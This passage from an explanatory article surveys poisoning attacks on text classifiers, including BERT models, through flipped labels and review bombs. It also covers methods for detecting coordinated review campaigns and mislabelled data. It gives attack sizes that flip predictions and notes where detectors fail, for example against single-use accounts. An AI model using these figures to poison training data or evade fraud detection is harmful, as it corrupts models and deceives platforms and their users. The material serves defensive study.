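Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit for models that do classify each group separately. If the data contain n examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. As in Kearns and Li's argument, adding the same number of examples with the opposite label produces a tie. In a set of 12,500 reviews with 100 groups, 125 false examples would be enough to do this in the smallest group. The proof doesn't cover models that learn across groups, as BERT evidently does to some extent, or developers who bring in outside information, such as a carefully labelled set of reviews from the group under attack.

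Filters have had mixed success against such attacks. Jagielski and colleagues tried TRIM, which repeatedly drops the examples the model fits worst, on face photographs. With two false examples per true one, TRIM removed all 48 points of damage in one group, but in another the damage was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it.

Larger models may be more vulnerable. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, trained four small versions of BERT to recognise toxic internet comments. They grouped comments by original label and by subject, as indicated by particular words, and then flipped two thirds of the labels in one group at a time. In the group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest model, and by 82 points for BERT Medium.

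Their explanation is that a larger model can learn a separate rule for a group, while a small one has to apply the same rule to everyone. In an experiment with points on a plane, logistic regression kept almost the same boundary after the attack because correctly labelled points nearby held it in place, whereas a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the attacked group. This doesn't show that logistic regression on word counts is safe, because there each title has its own weight.

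The effect of model size varied between groups. In the smallest groups, the attack barely worked on any model, with average damage of 4 points. In the largest, it worked about equally well on all of them. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT and one of the larger models in the test, was less accurate than BERT Tiny after the attack in 21 of 32 groups.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were generally easier to attack, so obscure films may not be the most exposed. When a film has few reviews, it takes fewer false ones to outnumber the honest ones, but the model seems to need enough examples to learn a rule for the film at all. Gupta and colleagues report that *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found no link between group size and vulnerability, but that study used linear SVMs and mostly census data.

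### How many labels decide one prediction?

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the fewest training labels that would have to change to reverse a given prediction. Their method estimates how far changing each label would move the prediction, without retraining the model for each one. It sorts the labels by that estimate and selects from the top of the list until the estimated probability crosses one half. The researchers then changed the selected labels and retrained the model to check whether the prediction flipped.

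They used logistic regression, both on word counts and on BERT features. For many test texts, the list came to less than 2 percent of the training set. The paper's abstract says relabelling this few can "always" reverse a prediction, but its own results don't support that claim. On film reviews, the method produced a list for every test sentence, but retraining reversed the prediction for only 72 percent of them with word counts and 73 percent with BERT features. On student essays, the figures were 40 and 39 percent.

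Two percent can also be a lot of labels. In a dataset of 25,000 reviews it would be 500, all chosen for their effect on a single text. Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 to change the prediction for every test sentence containing a given title. They used a different model and dataset, but the gap makes sense if a title is a feature that few other texts contain.

Neither a model's accuracy nor its confidence in a prediction shows how few label changes would reverse that prediction. Some high-confidence predictions depended on very few labels. When Yang and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the training labels, accuracy didn't noticeably fall, but reversing a prediction took fewer further changes.

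In another test, they planted a bias that resembles a campaign against one film or product. They gave every customer in a set of loan records an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely marked 90 percent of the reliable tag X customers as defaulters. For misclassified customers with tag X, on average 60 percent of the labels on the list came from the falsified records, compared with 23 percent for tag Y. A developer who finds suspicious predictions about one film could use the same method to trace them to particular reviews.

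### Swapping titles in fixed sentences

A developer can test whether a classifier has learned something about a title by changing only the title in a text, as Wallace and colleagues did for their test set. For example, the developer can run the sentence "The plot of *The Salt Road* is thin, but the acting makes up for it" through the classifier, then swap in the titles of other films and compare the results. If the classifier's output depends only on what the text expresses, the title should make almost no difference.

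Lukewarm sentences are worth including in the test because their classifications change first. Comparing log-odds is even better than comparing final classifications. In the naive Bayes example, the campaign moved the title's weight by 3.5, and it would move the log-odds of every sentence about the film by about that much. A rave review would still be classified as positive, so counting only changed classifications would miss the shift in that review.

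A film's title can also affect a classifier when nobody has attacked the film. *No Time to Die* contains the word "die", which may count against it. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the same sentences through a model trained without the added examples. A developer can do the same, and can also test several dozen comparison titles to see how much variation is normal. It makes sense to include the names of characters, actors and the studio, since campaigns often focus on them.

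An unusually low result doesn't prove there was a campaign, because if honest viewers hated a film, their reviews will also have given its title a negative weight. For better evidence, the developer can leave out the reviews from the days of the suspected campaign, retrain the classifier and repeat the swap. Whether a negative weight is a fault also depends on the task. A classifier of the text's sentiment shouldn't use the title at all, but one that predicts star ratings may reasonably predict low ratings for an unpopular film.

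### No experiment yet with a real review bomb

No published study seems to have trained a sentiment classifier with and without the reviews from a real review bomb and compared the two versions' predictions for the attacked item. Research on review bombs has mostly focused on detecting them. Poniszewska-Marańda, Hynasiński and Borowska (2025) review this work in *Detection techniques of review bombing through NLP and machine learning*.

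The closest evidence is probably from Coronado-Blázquez, who trained models on reviews of review-bombed games to detect the campaigns and found company names among the most predictive words. This would be expected if a classifier learns to associate names with the hostility around them. But he took the ranking from a naive Bayes model, which would give such names a strong weight even if the insults next to them already explained the low scores.

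Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, simulated an organised group of attackers. They used Reddit comments that 82 people had annotated for emotion, and picked 15 common words, including "government" and "religion". The simulated attackers marked every comment containing one of these words as negative, whatever it expressed. Up to half of the annotators were attackers, and the researchers tested the models only on the other annotators' judgements.

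An ordinary DistilBERT model did worse at every level of attack than two models that also received the annotator's identity, and the difference grew with the number of attackers. This is plausibly because a model that receives the source of each label can attribute unusual labels to particular annotators. The experiment captures the shared aim of a campaign, but a film title may have very few honestly labeled examples to offset the false ones, while frequent words such as "man" have thousands.

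Jagielski and colleagues also flipped labels in their experiments, as did Gupta and colleagues, and Wallace and colleagues gave their own sentences the wrong label. In all three studies, most of the false examples had labels that contradicted their text. In a real campaign, the text of most one-star reviews probably matches the rating, so these results are likely to exaggerate the harm that the same number of angry but consistent reviews would do, though nobody has measured by how much.

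Ribeiro (2026), in *Defusing the Bomb*, assembled data that could be used for such a measurement: 11.8 million Steam reviews from 89 review bombs that Valve's moderation had identified and that he confirmed by hand. He used them to study the campaigns and to build a detector. A researcher could train one classifier on all the reviews and another without those from the bombed periods, then test both by swapping the games' titles in the same set of sentences. The researcher could also sort the bombed reviews by whether their text agrees with their rating and add each kind to the training data separately. This would show whether openly hostile reviews teach a classifier as little about a title as the arithmetic suggests.

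## How are coordinated campaigns detected?

Since a hostile review can read exactly like an honest negative one, investigators look at when the reviews arrived, how the item's ratings changed, and what else the same accounts have rated. Showing that an item is under attack is usually much easier than identifying which reviews belong to the attack.

### Bursts in time

The simplest method is to count an item's reviews per day and look for days far above normal. Suppose a game usually gets 20 reviews a day. If reviewers act independently, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, so 35 reviews in a day would be unusual and 200 would be too many to attribute to chance. Real counts vary more because of weekends and sales, so it is safer to estimate the normal variation from the item's own past.

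Bursts can also have innocent causes. A discount brings many new players, but the share of negative reviews should stay roughly the same. If that share jumps from 20 to 80 percent, something has upset people, but it may be an update that broke the game. Investigators can use the dates of updates and announcements to check whether a burst followed a new version of the game or an unpopular statement by the studio. Steam's news items are one source of these dates. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of Steam reviews, drew on 44,421 of these items for 312 games, about two thirds of them announcements by developers.

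Counting reviews per day works badly for new releases such as *The Last of Us Part II*, which have no normal days to compare with, and it misses paid positive reviews that are posted a few at a time.

### Departure from earlier ratings

A campaign can change the mix of ratings without causing a burst. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, compare each new batch of an item's ratings with its earlier ones. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of stars ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an item has always received three stars and now gets equal numbers of ones and fives, its average is still three, but the distance is two stars. The measure can therefore detect a hostile wave and a counter-wave that cancel out in the average. The method subtracts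 the distance expected by chance, since even an ordinary small batch won't match the earlier ratings exactly.

To test it, Guo and colleagues planted campaigns in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used each product's first 120 ratings as its history, then changed six ratings in a later batch of 30 to five stars. This increased the distance by only 0.076 stars on average, and in about a third of the batches it didn't increase it at all. In unaltered later batches, ordinary drift moved the ratings about 0.10 stars from their history, after the correction for chance. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the average planted campaign would therefore go off for many products that nobody had attacked. The researchers could isolate the campaign's effect only because they had each batch with and without the false ratings, which no platform has.

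False praise can make ratings look more normal. In a test limited to products whose batches had at least nine ratings below five stars, changing three of those ratings to fives moved the batch 0.06 stars closer to the product's past ratings, while changing nine moved it 0.16 stars further away. These batches were probably worse than usual, so the first few false ratings brought them back towards normal.

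A new game has no history to compare against, but critics' scores can be used instead. Coronado-Blázquez used a four-point gap between critics' and users' scores to select 68 probably bombed games. The largest gap in his data was 7 points, for *Tom Clancy's The Division 2: Warlords of New York*, which critics scored 7.9 and users 0.9. No game had a user score more than 4 points above the critics' score, and he takes this asymmetry as a symptom of review bombing. That is reasonable, but critics presumably also give very low scores less often than users do, which leaves less room for a large gap in the other direction.

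### Account age and history

Accounts registered for a campaign are likely to be new and have no other reviews, but short histories are common among reviewers in general. In the Steam data from *Ask More, Hear Less*, reviewers with only one review on record wrote 18.8 percent of the reviews from January 2017 to September 2019 and 27.5 percent of those from December 2019 to January 2021.

The share of one-time reviewers is more useful as a signal about the item. A jump from 25 percent to 79 percent, the share for *The Last of Us Part II*, would show that something unusual had happened, but not that the accounts were fake.

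Steam also records how long each reviewer had played the game. Someone who bought a game only to attack it would probably have played very little, but people also stop playing games they dislike, so deleting reviews with little playtime would remove many honest complaints. Of the 2017–2019 reviews by people with less than two hours of play, 65 percent were positive, compared with 81 percent of all reviews.

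### Near-duplicate texts

People who run many accounts sometimes reuse the same text with small changes. A common way to find such texts is to list every run of three consecutive words in each review, then divide the number of runs that two reviews share by the number of distinct runs in the two reviews combined. "Worst film of the year, do not watch" and "The worst film of the year, do not bother" share five of eight runs, so their similarity is 0.63. Two independent reviews of this length would rarely share more than one or two runs.

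The method needs fairly long texts. Half of the Steam reviews from 2017 to 2019 had about 24 characters or fewer, and many honest players will write "great game" or something similar. Matching texts also don't prove that one person wrote them. Coronado-Blázquez notes that many zero- and one-point reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* and a similar game contained only the boycott slogan "go woke, go broke". Thousands of people could have picked it up from one another without coordinating.

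### Words typical of a campaign

Coronado-Blázquez also tested whether a classifier could recognise review bombing from the words alone. He reduced each of the 52,863 reviews of the 68 games to weighted counts of 1,000 words. Naive Bayes was the most accurate of the four classifiers he tried, scoring 0.88 on reviews not used in training, while the others scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Naive Bayes missed 27 percent of the reviews labelled as bombing and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the rest.

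However, he labeled a review as bombing if its score was 1.0 or lower, because he had no record of who had taken part in a campaign. A player who gave a 0 because the game kept crashing would be in the bombing class, while a campaigner who gave a 2 would not. The experiment therefore shows that a review's words predict a very low score, which a sentiment classifier already does, but it provides no evidence that the words reveal coordination. A better test would compare very low-scoring reviews from a known campaign with equally low-scoring reviews by people outside it.

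Even if a detector had these error rates for campaign reviews, most of the reviews it flagged could be honest when campaigns are rare. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 reviews belong to a campaign. The detector catches 73 percent of them, or 1,460. It also flags 4 percent of the 98,000 honest reviews, or 3,920. Only 1,460 of the 5,380 flagged reviews, about 27 percent, belong to the campaign.

| Campaign's share of all reviews | Share of flagged reviews that belong to the campaign |
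|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 35% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% |

The accuracy and error rates that Coronado-Blázquez reports imply that about 35 percent of his test reviews were in the bombing class, so most of the detector's alarms in that test were correct. In a general collection of reviews, most alarms would be false. In the 2 percent example, deleting every flagged review would remove almost three honest reviews for each campaign review. The deleted honest reviews would probably include many of the angriest ones, leaving too little strong criticism in the data.

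It makes more sense to look for unusual items and dates before judging individual reviews. During the worst days of a campaign, half of an item's reviews may come from the campaign, and a detector with the same error rates would be correct on 95 percent of the reviews it flagged. But the error rates might change, because honest reviewers of a controversial game may use many of the same words as the campaigners.

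### Groups that rate the same items

Accounts that post varied texts over many months may still rate the same items far more often than they would by chance. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) uses such overlap to find fraudulent Likes of Facebook Pages. It looks for accounts that liked the same Pages at about the same times, and needs only a record of who liked what and when.

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, ignore the times and look for unusually dense groups in a network of accounts and products, where a link means that an account reviewed a product. In the simplest version, the score of a group is

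links inside the group ÷ (accounts in the group + products in the group).

Suppose accounts A, B and C each reviewed the same lamp, kettle and chair. Account D reviewed the lamp and a radio, while E and F reviewed only the radio. The method starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or product with the fewest links.

| Removed | Links left | Accounts and products left | Score |
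|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 | 1.30 |
| E | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| F | 11 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Radio | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| D | 9 | 6 | **1.50** |
| A | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |

The score is highest when only A, B, C, the lamp, the kettle and the chair are left, so the method flags them as the suspicious group. Hooi and colleagues proved that this procedure always finds a group with at least half the highest possible score.

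Fake accounts often review popular products as well, to look normal. If A, B and C had each reviewed a bestselling phone, adding the phone to their group would raise the group's score to 12 ÷ 7, or 1.71, and the method would report the phone too. FRAUDAR therefore gives each link a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), where d is the number of reviews the product has. If the phone has about 1,000 reviews, the group scores 0.71 without it and 0.67 with it, so the phone is left out. The weight depends only on the product, so accounts can't lower their group's score by reviewing other products.

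In one test, the researchers planted 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a network of 2,000 Amazon accounts and 2,000 products. FRAUDAR identified the fake accounts with an F1 above 0.95 once each had reviewed about 8 of the 200 planted products. This held when the fake accounts also reviewed popular products, and when the fraudsters used hijacked accounts with a history of honest reviews.

The method also found a suspicious group in a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68 percent of the possible links present. The researchers checked random samples by hand, without knowing which accounts the method had flagged. They judged 57 percent of the followers and 40 percent of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 percent of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. This is good evidence that the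 group was unusual, but many of its members showed no clear sign of fraud.

A review bomb is a hard case for this approach. If n accounts all review the same game and no others, they form a group with n links and n + 1 members, so the unweighted score is always below 1. Twenty thousand accounts that attack a single game would score lower than A, B and C. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a similar problem on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 targets. In this group, the share of possible links that existed was close to normal.

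*Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) starts from a single app and links the accounts that reviewed it, with stronger links between accounts that share more of their other activity. It then repeatedly splits this network where the links are weakest, until each part looks like the work of one paid worker. This can separate several workers who promoted the same app, but only if each worker's accounts also share other activity.

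Companies outside the review business also use dense-group searches. *Dupin* (2025) describes a fast version developed with Grab, a payment and food delivery company in Southeast Asia, to find groups that abuse coupons and rebates through repeated transactions.

### Scores for groups and reviewers

Group-spam methods first find sets of accounts that reviewed several of the same products. They then score each set, for example by how close together in time its reviews were posted, how similar the texts are and how much its ratings differ from everyone else's. Newer versions often train a neural network on the links between accounts and products, so the estimate for one account also depends on the accounts linked to it through products.

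*Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a network was 89.8 percent accurate on Amazon data, but 74.5 percent accurate for products with fewer than 50 reviews. The 89.8 percent probably doesn't describe the whole dataset, because all four of the paper's headline measures are identical to those for products with more than 200 reviews. On those products, an ordinary graph network had a slightly higher F1 than the new method (0.879 against 0.872). The results still suggest that detection is weakest for products with few reviews, where a small campaign can change the ratings most.

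Reviewer-reliability methods estimate product quality and reviewer trustworthiness together. They first average each product's ratings. They then give less weight to reviewers whose ratings are usually far from the averages, recalculate the averages, and repeat these two steps until the averages and weights stabilize.

This method can fail when a campaign outnumbers the honest reviewers. Suppose 10 honest reviewers give a lamp five stars, 30 campaigners give it one star, and none of them has rated anything else. The first average is 2 stars. The honest ratings are 3 stars from that average and the campaign's ratings are only 1 star from it, so the method gives the honest reviewers less weight, and the next average is even lower.

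Guo and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by measuring how far each batch departs from the item's history before they look at who posted in it. They then add that amount to the score of every account that took part. An honest person who reviews one attacked product has their score raised only once, while an account that appears in many attacked batches accumulates a high score.

When each planted account posted only once, this score had an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.626 with four reviews per account and 0.797 with sixteen. However, counting each account's reviews gave an AUC of 0.998 as soon as the planted accounts had posted twice, because few of the real reviewers in the comparison appeared more than once. In a fairer test against simulated honest accounts that were just as active on the same products, the score reached an AUC of 0.744 with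 eight reviews per account. In a search among about 1.7 million real accounts, an investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts ranked by the score to find half of the planted ones, but only 907 ranked by activity.

Combining signals can improve detection. Guo and colleagues planted one set of accounts that distorted ratings without working in fixed teams, and another that worked in teams without distorting ratings. The AUC was 0.624 for their score alone, 0.750 for a count of shared products, and 0.874 for the two combined. The gain may be smaller on real campaigns, because they designed each set to evade one of the two signals.

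### Agreement between raters

If several people label the same texts, their disagreements show who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. It estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake and weights their answers accordingly. For example, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for her answer. If two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time both disagree with her, their combined odds against her answer are only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the overall odds still favour it by 4 to 1.

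The calculation starts with the majority answers as provisional labels, since the correct ones are unknown. It estimates each rater's error rates from these labels, uses the rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

The model can't work with ordinary reviews because each text has only one rating, from its own author. The data then give one number, the share of positive labels, while the model has three unknowns: the true share of positive texts and the error rates for positive and negative texts. If 60 percent of the labels are positive, perhaps 60 percent of the texts are positive and every label is right, or perhaps half of the texts are positive and a fifth of the negative ones are mislabeled. There is no way to tell which from the labels alone. With the same two raters on every text, there are three independent numbers and five unknowns. With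 three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is enough if the raters make their mistakes independently and are right more often than wrong.

A developer could pay several readers to label each text. Their answers would show what the text expresses, so a hostile review whose text matches its rating would still pass. Alternatively, the developer could treat each product as the item to label and each customer's rating as one answer. That gives many answers per product, but people in a campaign don't make their mistakes independently.

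Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured what coordinated raters can do to a system that looks for agreement. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Its algorithm models each rating as

general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias).

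The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, so the algorithm can attribute one-sided support to shared bias. A note therefore needs support from people with different views to get a high helpfulness estimate. A filter also removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's final decisions.

The researchers ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. A coordinated group of raters rated most notes honestly but gave low ratings to helpful notes that leaned in one direction. When the group made up about 20 percent of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. Helpful notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. A group of 5 to 19 percent was enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the other raters were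 and which notes they chose to rate.

In a related simulation, uncoordinated bad raters gave low ratings to helpful notes of every kind. The filter removed most of them while they were few, but stopped working once they made up about 12 percent of all raters. By then they had shifted the decisions the filter compared their ratings against, so their ratings no longer looked wrong. The coordinated raters' honest ratings of other notes may also have counted in their favour.

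The simulation shows that raters who are honest about most things can defeat an agreement test on one target while the system works normally elsewhere. Its exact percentages don't apply to product reviews, since they come from simulated raters and depend on X's threshold for publishing a note. Even without bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes. The bad raters did leave a trace, because the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for such drops, though this requires knowing which notes belong to the targeted group. For reviews, the product's name identifies the group.

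### Real people who take part once

Detection is hardest when a campaign consists of real people who each post once. Much of the *Last of Us* campaign was like this, as far as Cantone and colleagues could tell. Account histories can't help much, since the AUC for single-use accounts was 0.500. The subject of a review can't help much either, because campaigners and honest players may both complain about the plot. Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than three reviews from their Amazon data before training, because they thought fake review groups were less likely to influence these reviewers, so their accuracy figures don't apply to this kind of campaign.

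A developer can still estimate the size of such a campaign. Suppose 10 percent of a product's reviews normally have one star, but 600 of its 1,000 reviews in one week do. If honest reviewers rated as usual, the other 400 reviews are 90 percent of the honest ones, so there were about 444 honest reviews, 44 of them with one star. The remaining 556 one-star reviews are the estimated size of the campaign. This calculation doesn't show which 44 of the 600 one-star reviews are honest, and it overestimates the campaign if the product actually got worse that week.

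### Machine-written reviews

Language models can produce many differently worded reviews with little effort, which makes near-duplicate searches less useful. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) defines a fake review as one that does not reflect the reviewer's real opinion, whether a person or a machine wrote it. By that definition, a customer's sincere complaint is not fake even when a language model writes it up, so a perfect detector of machine-written text would still flag some honest reviews.

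Hooi and colleagues point out that spammers can choose their words to avoid detection, but that every fake review adds a link between an account and a product. Methods that ignore the text therefore have an advantage. FRAUDAR, CopyCatch and the method by Guo and colleagues would give the same results if a language model had written every review, but they would still miss a campaign that uses each account only once.

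## How are wrong labels found inside a dataset?

Many public datasets contain only texts and labels, without the accounts and dates that help reveal a campaign. A developer who downloads one can still check whether each label fits its text. Reading millions of texts is impractical, so most methods use a model to find labels that look doubtful. The developer then removes those examples, relabels them or gives them less weight in training. This is called data cleaning, or sanitization in security papers.

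The model that checks the labels has usually been trained on them. This works if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar texts, as they usually do when errors are accidental.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. For reviews with two labels, it has five steps:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. Repeat this until every review has an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that never saw that review's label.
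2. Calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold for "positive" is the average probability of "positive" among the reviews labelled positive. Suppose it is 85 percent, and the threshold for "negative" is 80 percent.
3. Compare each prediction with the thresholds. Suppose a review has the label "negative", but the model gives it a 93 percent probability of being positive. That is above 85 percent, so the method counts the review as labelled negative but likely positive. At 75 percent, the review would reach neither threshold, and the method would leave it out of the count.
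4. Enter the counts in a table of recorded labels against likely labels, and scale each row up to the full number of reviews with that label.
5. Rank the reviews by how strongly the model disagrees with their labels, and remove the estimated number of errors from the top of the list.

In this invented example, each label has 10,000 reviews, some of which reach neither threshold:

| Recorded label | Likely negative | Likely positive | Estimated share wrong | Estimated errors in 10,000 |
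|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5,700 | 300 | 5% | 500 |
| Positive | 70 | 6,930 | 1% | 100 |

The separate thresholds matter when a model favours one class. In the Amazon data that Northcutt and colleagues used, 79 percent of the reviews have five stars, so a model may assign high probabilities to "five stars" too often. The threshold for that class then rises as well, so a review needs a higher probability to count as likely five-star.

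After the removal, the method increases the weight of the remaining examples to compensate. In the table, an estimated 10,400 reviews are truly positive (9,900 with the right label and 500 with the wrong one). Only 9,900 of them remain, so each counts about 1.05 times.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The predicted probabilities can be somewhat inaccurate, but the noise must be class-conditional. Errors that concentrate on one film are feature-dependent, so the proof doesn't cover them.

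### How many labels are wrong in IMDB and Amazon reviews?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and paid people to check the results. They estimated that 2.9 percent of labels were wrong in the IMDB test set and 3.9 percent in a collection of almost 10 million Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars.

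Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked all 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews and a random 1,000 of the 533,249 flagged Amazon reviews. Five workers judged each review.

| Workers' verdict on the flagged reviews | IMDB | Amazon sample |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the recorded label | 585 (45%) | 268 (27%) |
| Majority for the label the model suggested | 173 (13%) | 302 (30%) |
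| No majority | 552 (42%) | 430 (43%) |

The published error rates include reviews on which the workers reached no majority. If we count a label as wrong only when a majority chose a different one, the rate falls to 0.7 percent for IMDB and about 1.6 percent for Amazon. The IMDB figure is roughly in line with a hand count by Martins and colleagues, who found that 1.3 percent of ordinary users' film reviews clearly contradicted their scores. Most of the other doubtful labels belong to texts that careful readers interpret in different ways.

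Both rates could also be too low, because the workers saw only flagged reviews. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs, experts also examined a sample of unflagged images and judged 16 percent mislabelled, which raised the estimate for the whole set from 6 to about 20 percent. The researchers made this check only for ImageNet, so nobody knows how many wrong labels the method missed among the reviews.

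Wrong test labels can also mislead a developer choosing between models. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. The classifier that ranked last on the original labels ranked first on the corrected ones, perhaps because larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. The ranking on the whole test set barely changed, since these photographs were only about 3 percent of it.

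### Ranking by loss or margin

A simpler approach is to skip the table and inspect the labels that agree least with a model's predictions. Two common measures are the loss, −ln(probability of the recorded label), and the margin, the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most likely alternative. For the review labelled negative with a 93 percent probability of being positive, the loss is −ln(0.07) = 2.66 and the margin is 0.07 − 0.93 = −0.86.

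With only two classes, both measures rank the reviews in the same order, because both depend only on the probability the model gives the recorded label. Whether the model was trained on that label matters more. Training loss is computed on labels the model was trained on, so once the model memorises a wrong label, that label's loss is no longer unusually high.

Yuan and colleagues argue against a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every text with a loss above 1, because a cut-off that suits the second pass through the data would miss many errors by the sixth. Their method instead fits two bell curves to the losses on each pass, one for low losses and one for high, and estimates which curve each text belongs to. It also compares BERT with a smaller network without pretraining, since the two memorise wrong labels at different speeds.

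A text can also have a high loss because it is hard to classify. Northcutt and colleagues list the 20 Amazon reviews with the most extreme margins among those flagged by confident learning. One five-star review reads "don't waist your money on this", so its label is almost certainly a mistake. Another review, "So this is what today's music has become?", has one star, but the model's suggested label was five. One star fits the review's sarcasm, which the classifier couldn't recognise because it averages over words and short phrases.

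### Asking the neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, compare each example with the k most similar ones, without using a classifier. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold, the example gets that label. Suppose a one-star review says "beautiful and moving", and eight of its ten neighbours are labelled positive. With a threshold of 50 percent, the method changes the review's label to positive.

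The researchers tested this on three datasets, flipping the labels that would most damage a linear classifier. The closest to review text was Spambase, in which each email is a list of 54 measurements such as word frequencies. Flipping 20 percent of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 4.5. Relabelling brought the error close to its level on clean data. Without an attack, the method made the classifier slightly worse, because it changed some correct labels.

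Paudice and colleagues used training sets of only 100 examples each and chose k using another 100 trusted examples. The most damaging label flips are also fairly easy to find this way, since they tend to lie deep inside the opposite class, far from other examples with the same label. The researchers left for future work attacks in which the false examples support one another.

### Tracing a prediction back to its training examples

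Unlike the methods so far, which start from the labels, influence estimation starts from a prediction. For example, if the classifier marks a favourable review of *The Salt Road* as negative, influence estimation looks for the training examples responsible.

One estimator, TracIn, works from saved copies of the model. At each saved stage of training, it asks how far a training step on one review would have moved the model towards the prediction in question, and adds up the answers. For the logistic regression in the lamp example, the contribution at each stage is proportional to

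(y₁ − p₁) × (y₂ − p₂) × (x₁·x₂).

The first factor is the training review's label minus the classifier's estimate. The second is the same gap for the traced review, with the classifier's own answer as the label. The third is the number of words the two reviews share. Suppose the traced review is favourable, but the classifier gives it a 28 percent probability of being positive and so labels it negative. Its gap is then 0 − 0.28 = −0.28. A neutral one-star training review with an estimate of 0.3 and three shared words contributes (−0.3) × (−0.28) × 3 = 0.25. An openly hostile one with an estimate of 0.01 and the same number of shared words contributes 0.008, about a thirtieth as much.

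A thousand openly hostile reviews would still contribute more in total than ten neutral ones, but none would rank high individually. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this a low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* and show that several popular estimators share it. They correct for it by comparing only the direction, not the size, of the changes two examples make to the model's weights.

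To demonstrate the problem, the researchers added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, and trained a model to put the zeros in the same class as the aeroplanes. When they traced the model's predictions for new zeros back to the training data, the existing estimators failed to rank the 150 training zeros near the top. The corrected versions scored up to 25 times as high on a measure that combines the share of zeros found with the share of false alarms.

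Hammoudeh and Lowd also use these estimates to find an attack's target. They look for predictions with unusually many highly influential training examples. They assume that an attacker can add only a few examples, so each must have a large effect. They report success against attacks on image, speech and text models, in the best cases finding every malicious example with no false alarms. The assumption may not hold for a review bomb, because thousands of people can each contribute a little.

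The search is easier for a developer who already suspects that a particular film was targeted, because they can start from its misclassified reviews, as Wallace and colleagues did with the Bond film.

### Language models as checkers

A large language model can label a text without training on the suspect dataset. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel texts that two smaller models had marked as doubtful. The prompt included five similar texts with apparently reliable labels. They collected five answers for each text and used the most common one as the new label.

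The researchers added artificial errors to the IMDB labels and measured the accuracy of the final classifier. BERT scored 93.0 percent with the original labels.

| Errors added to IMDB | Ordinary BERT | Confident learning | Yuan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 84.4% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| 40%, random | 64.9% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| 20%, dependent on the text | 86.3% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
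| 40%, dependent on the text | 74.7% | 78.0% | 90.2% |

Confident learning was least accurate with 40 percent text-dependent errors, which break its main assumption. But the comparison overstates the need for elaborate cleaning. With early stopping alone, Zhu and colleagues' BERT had reached 92.1 percent on IMDB with 20 percent random flips and 85.9 percent with 40 percent, better than confident learning did here. GPT-3.5 classified the IMDB test reviews with 90.8 percent accuracy without any training examples, so in the bottom row a developer would have done slightly better by using it to classify the reviews directly.

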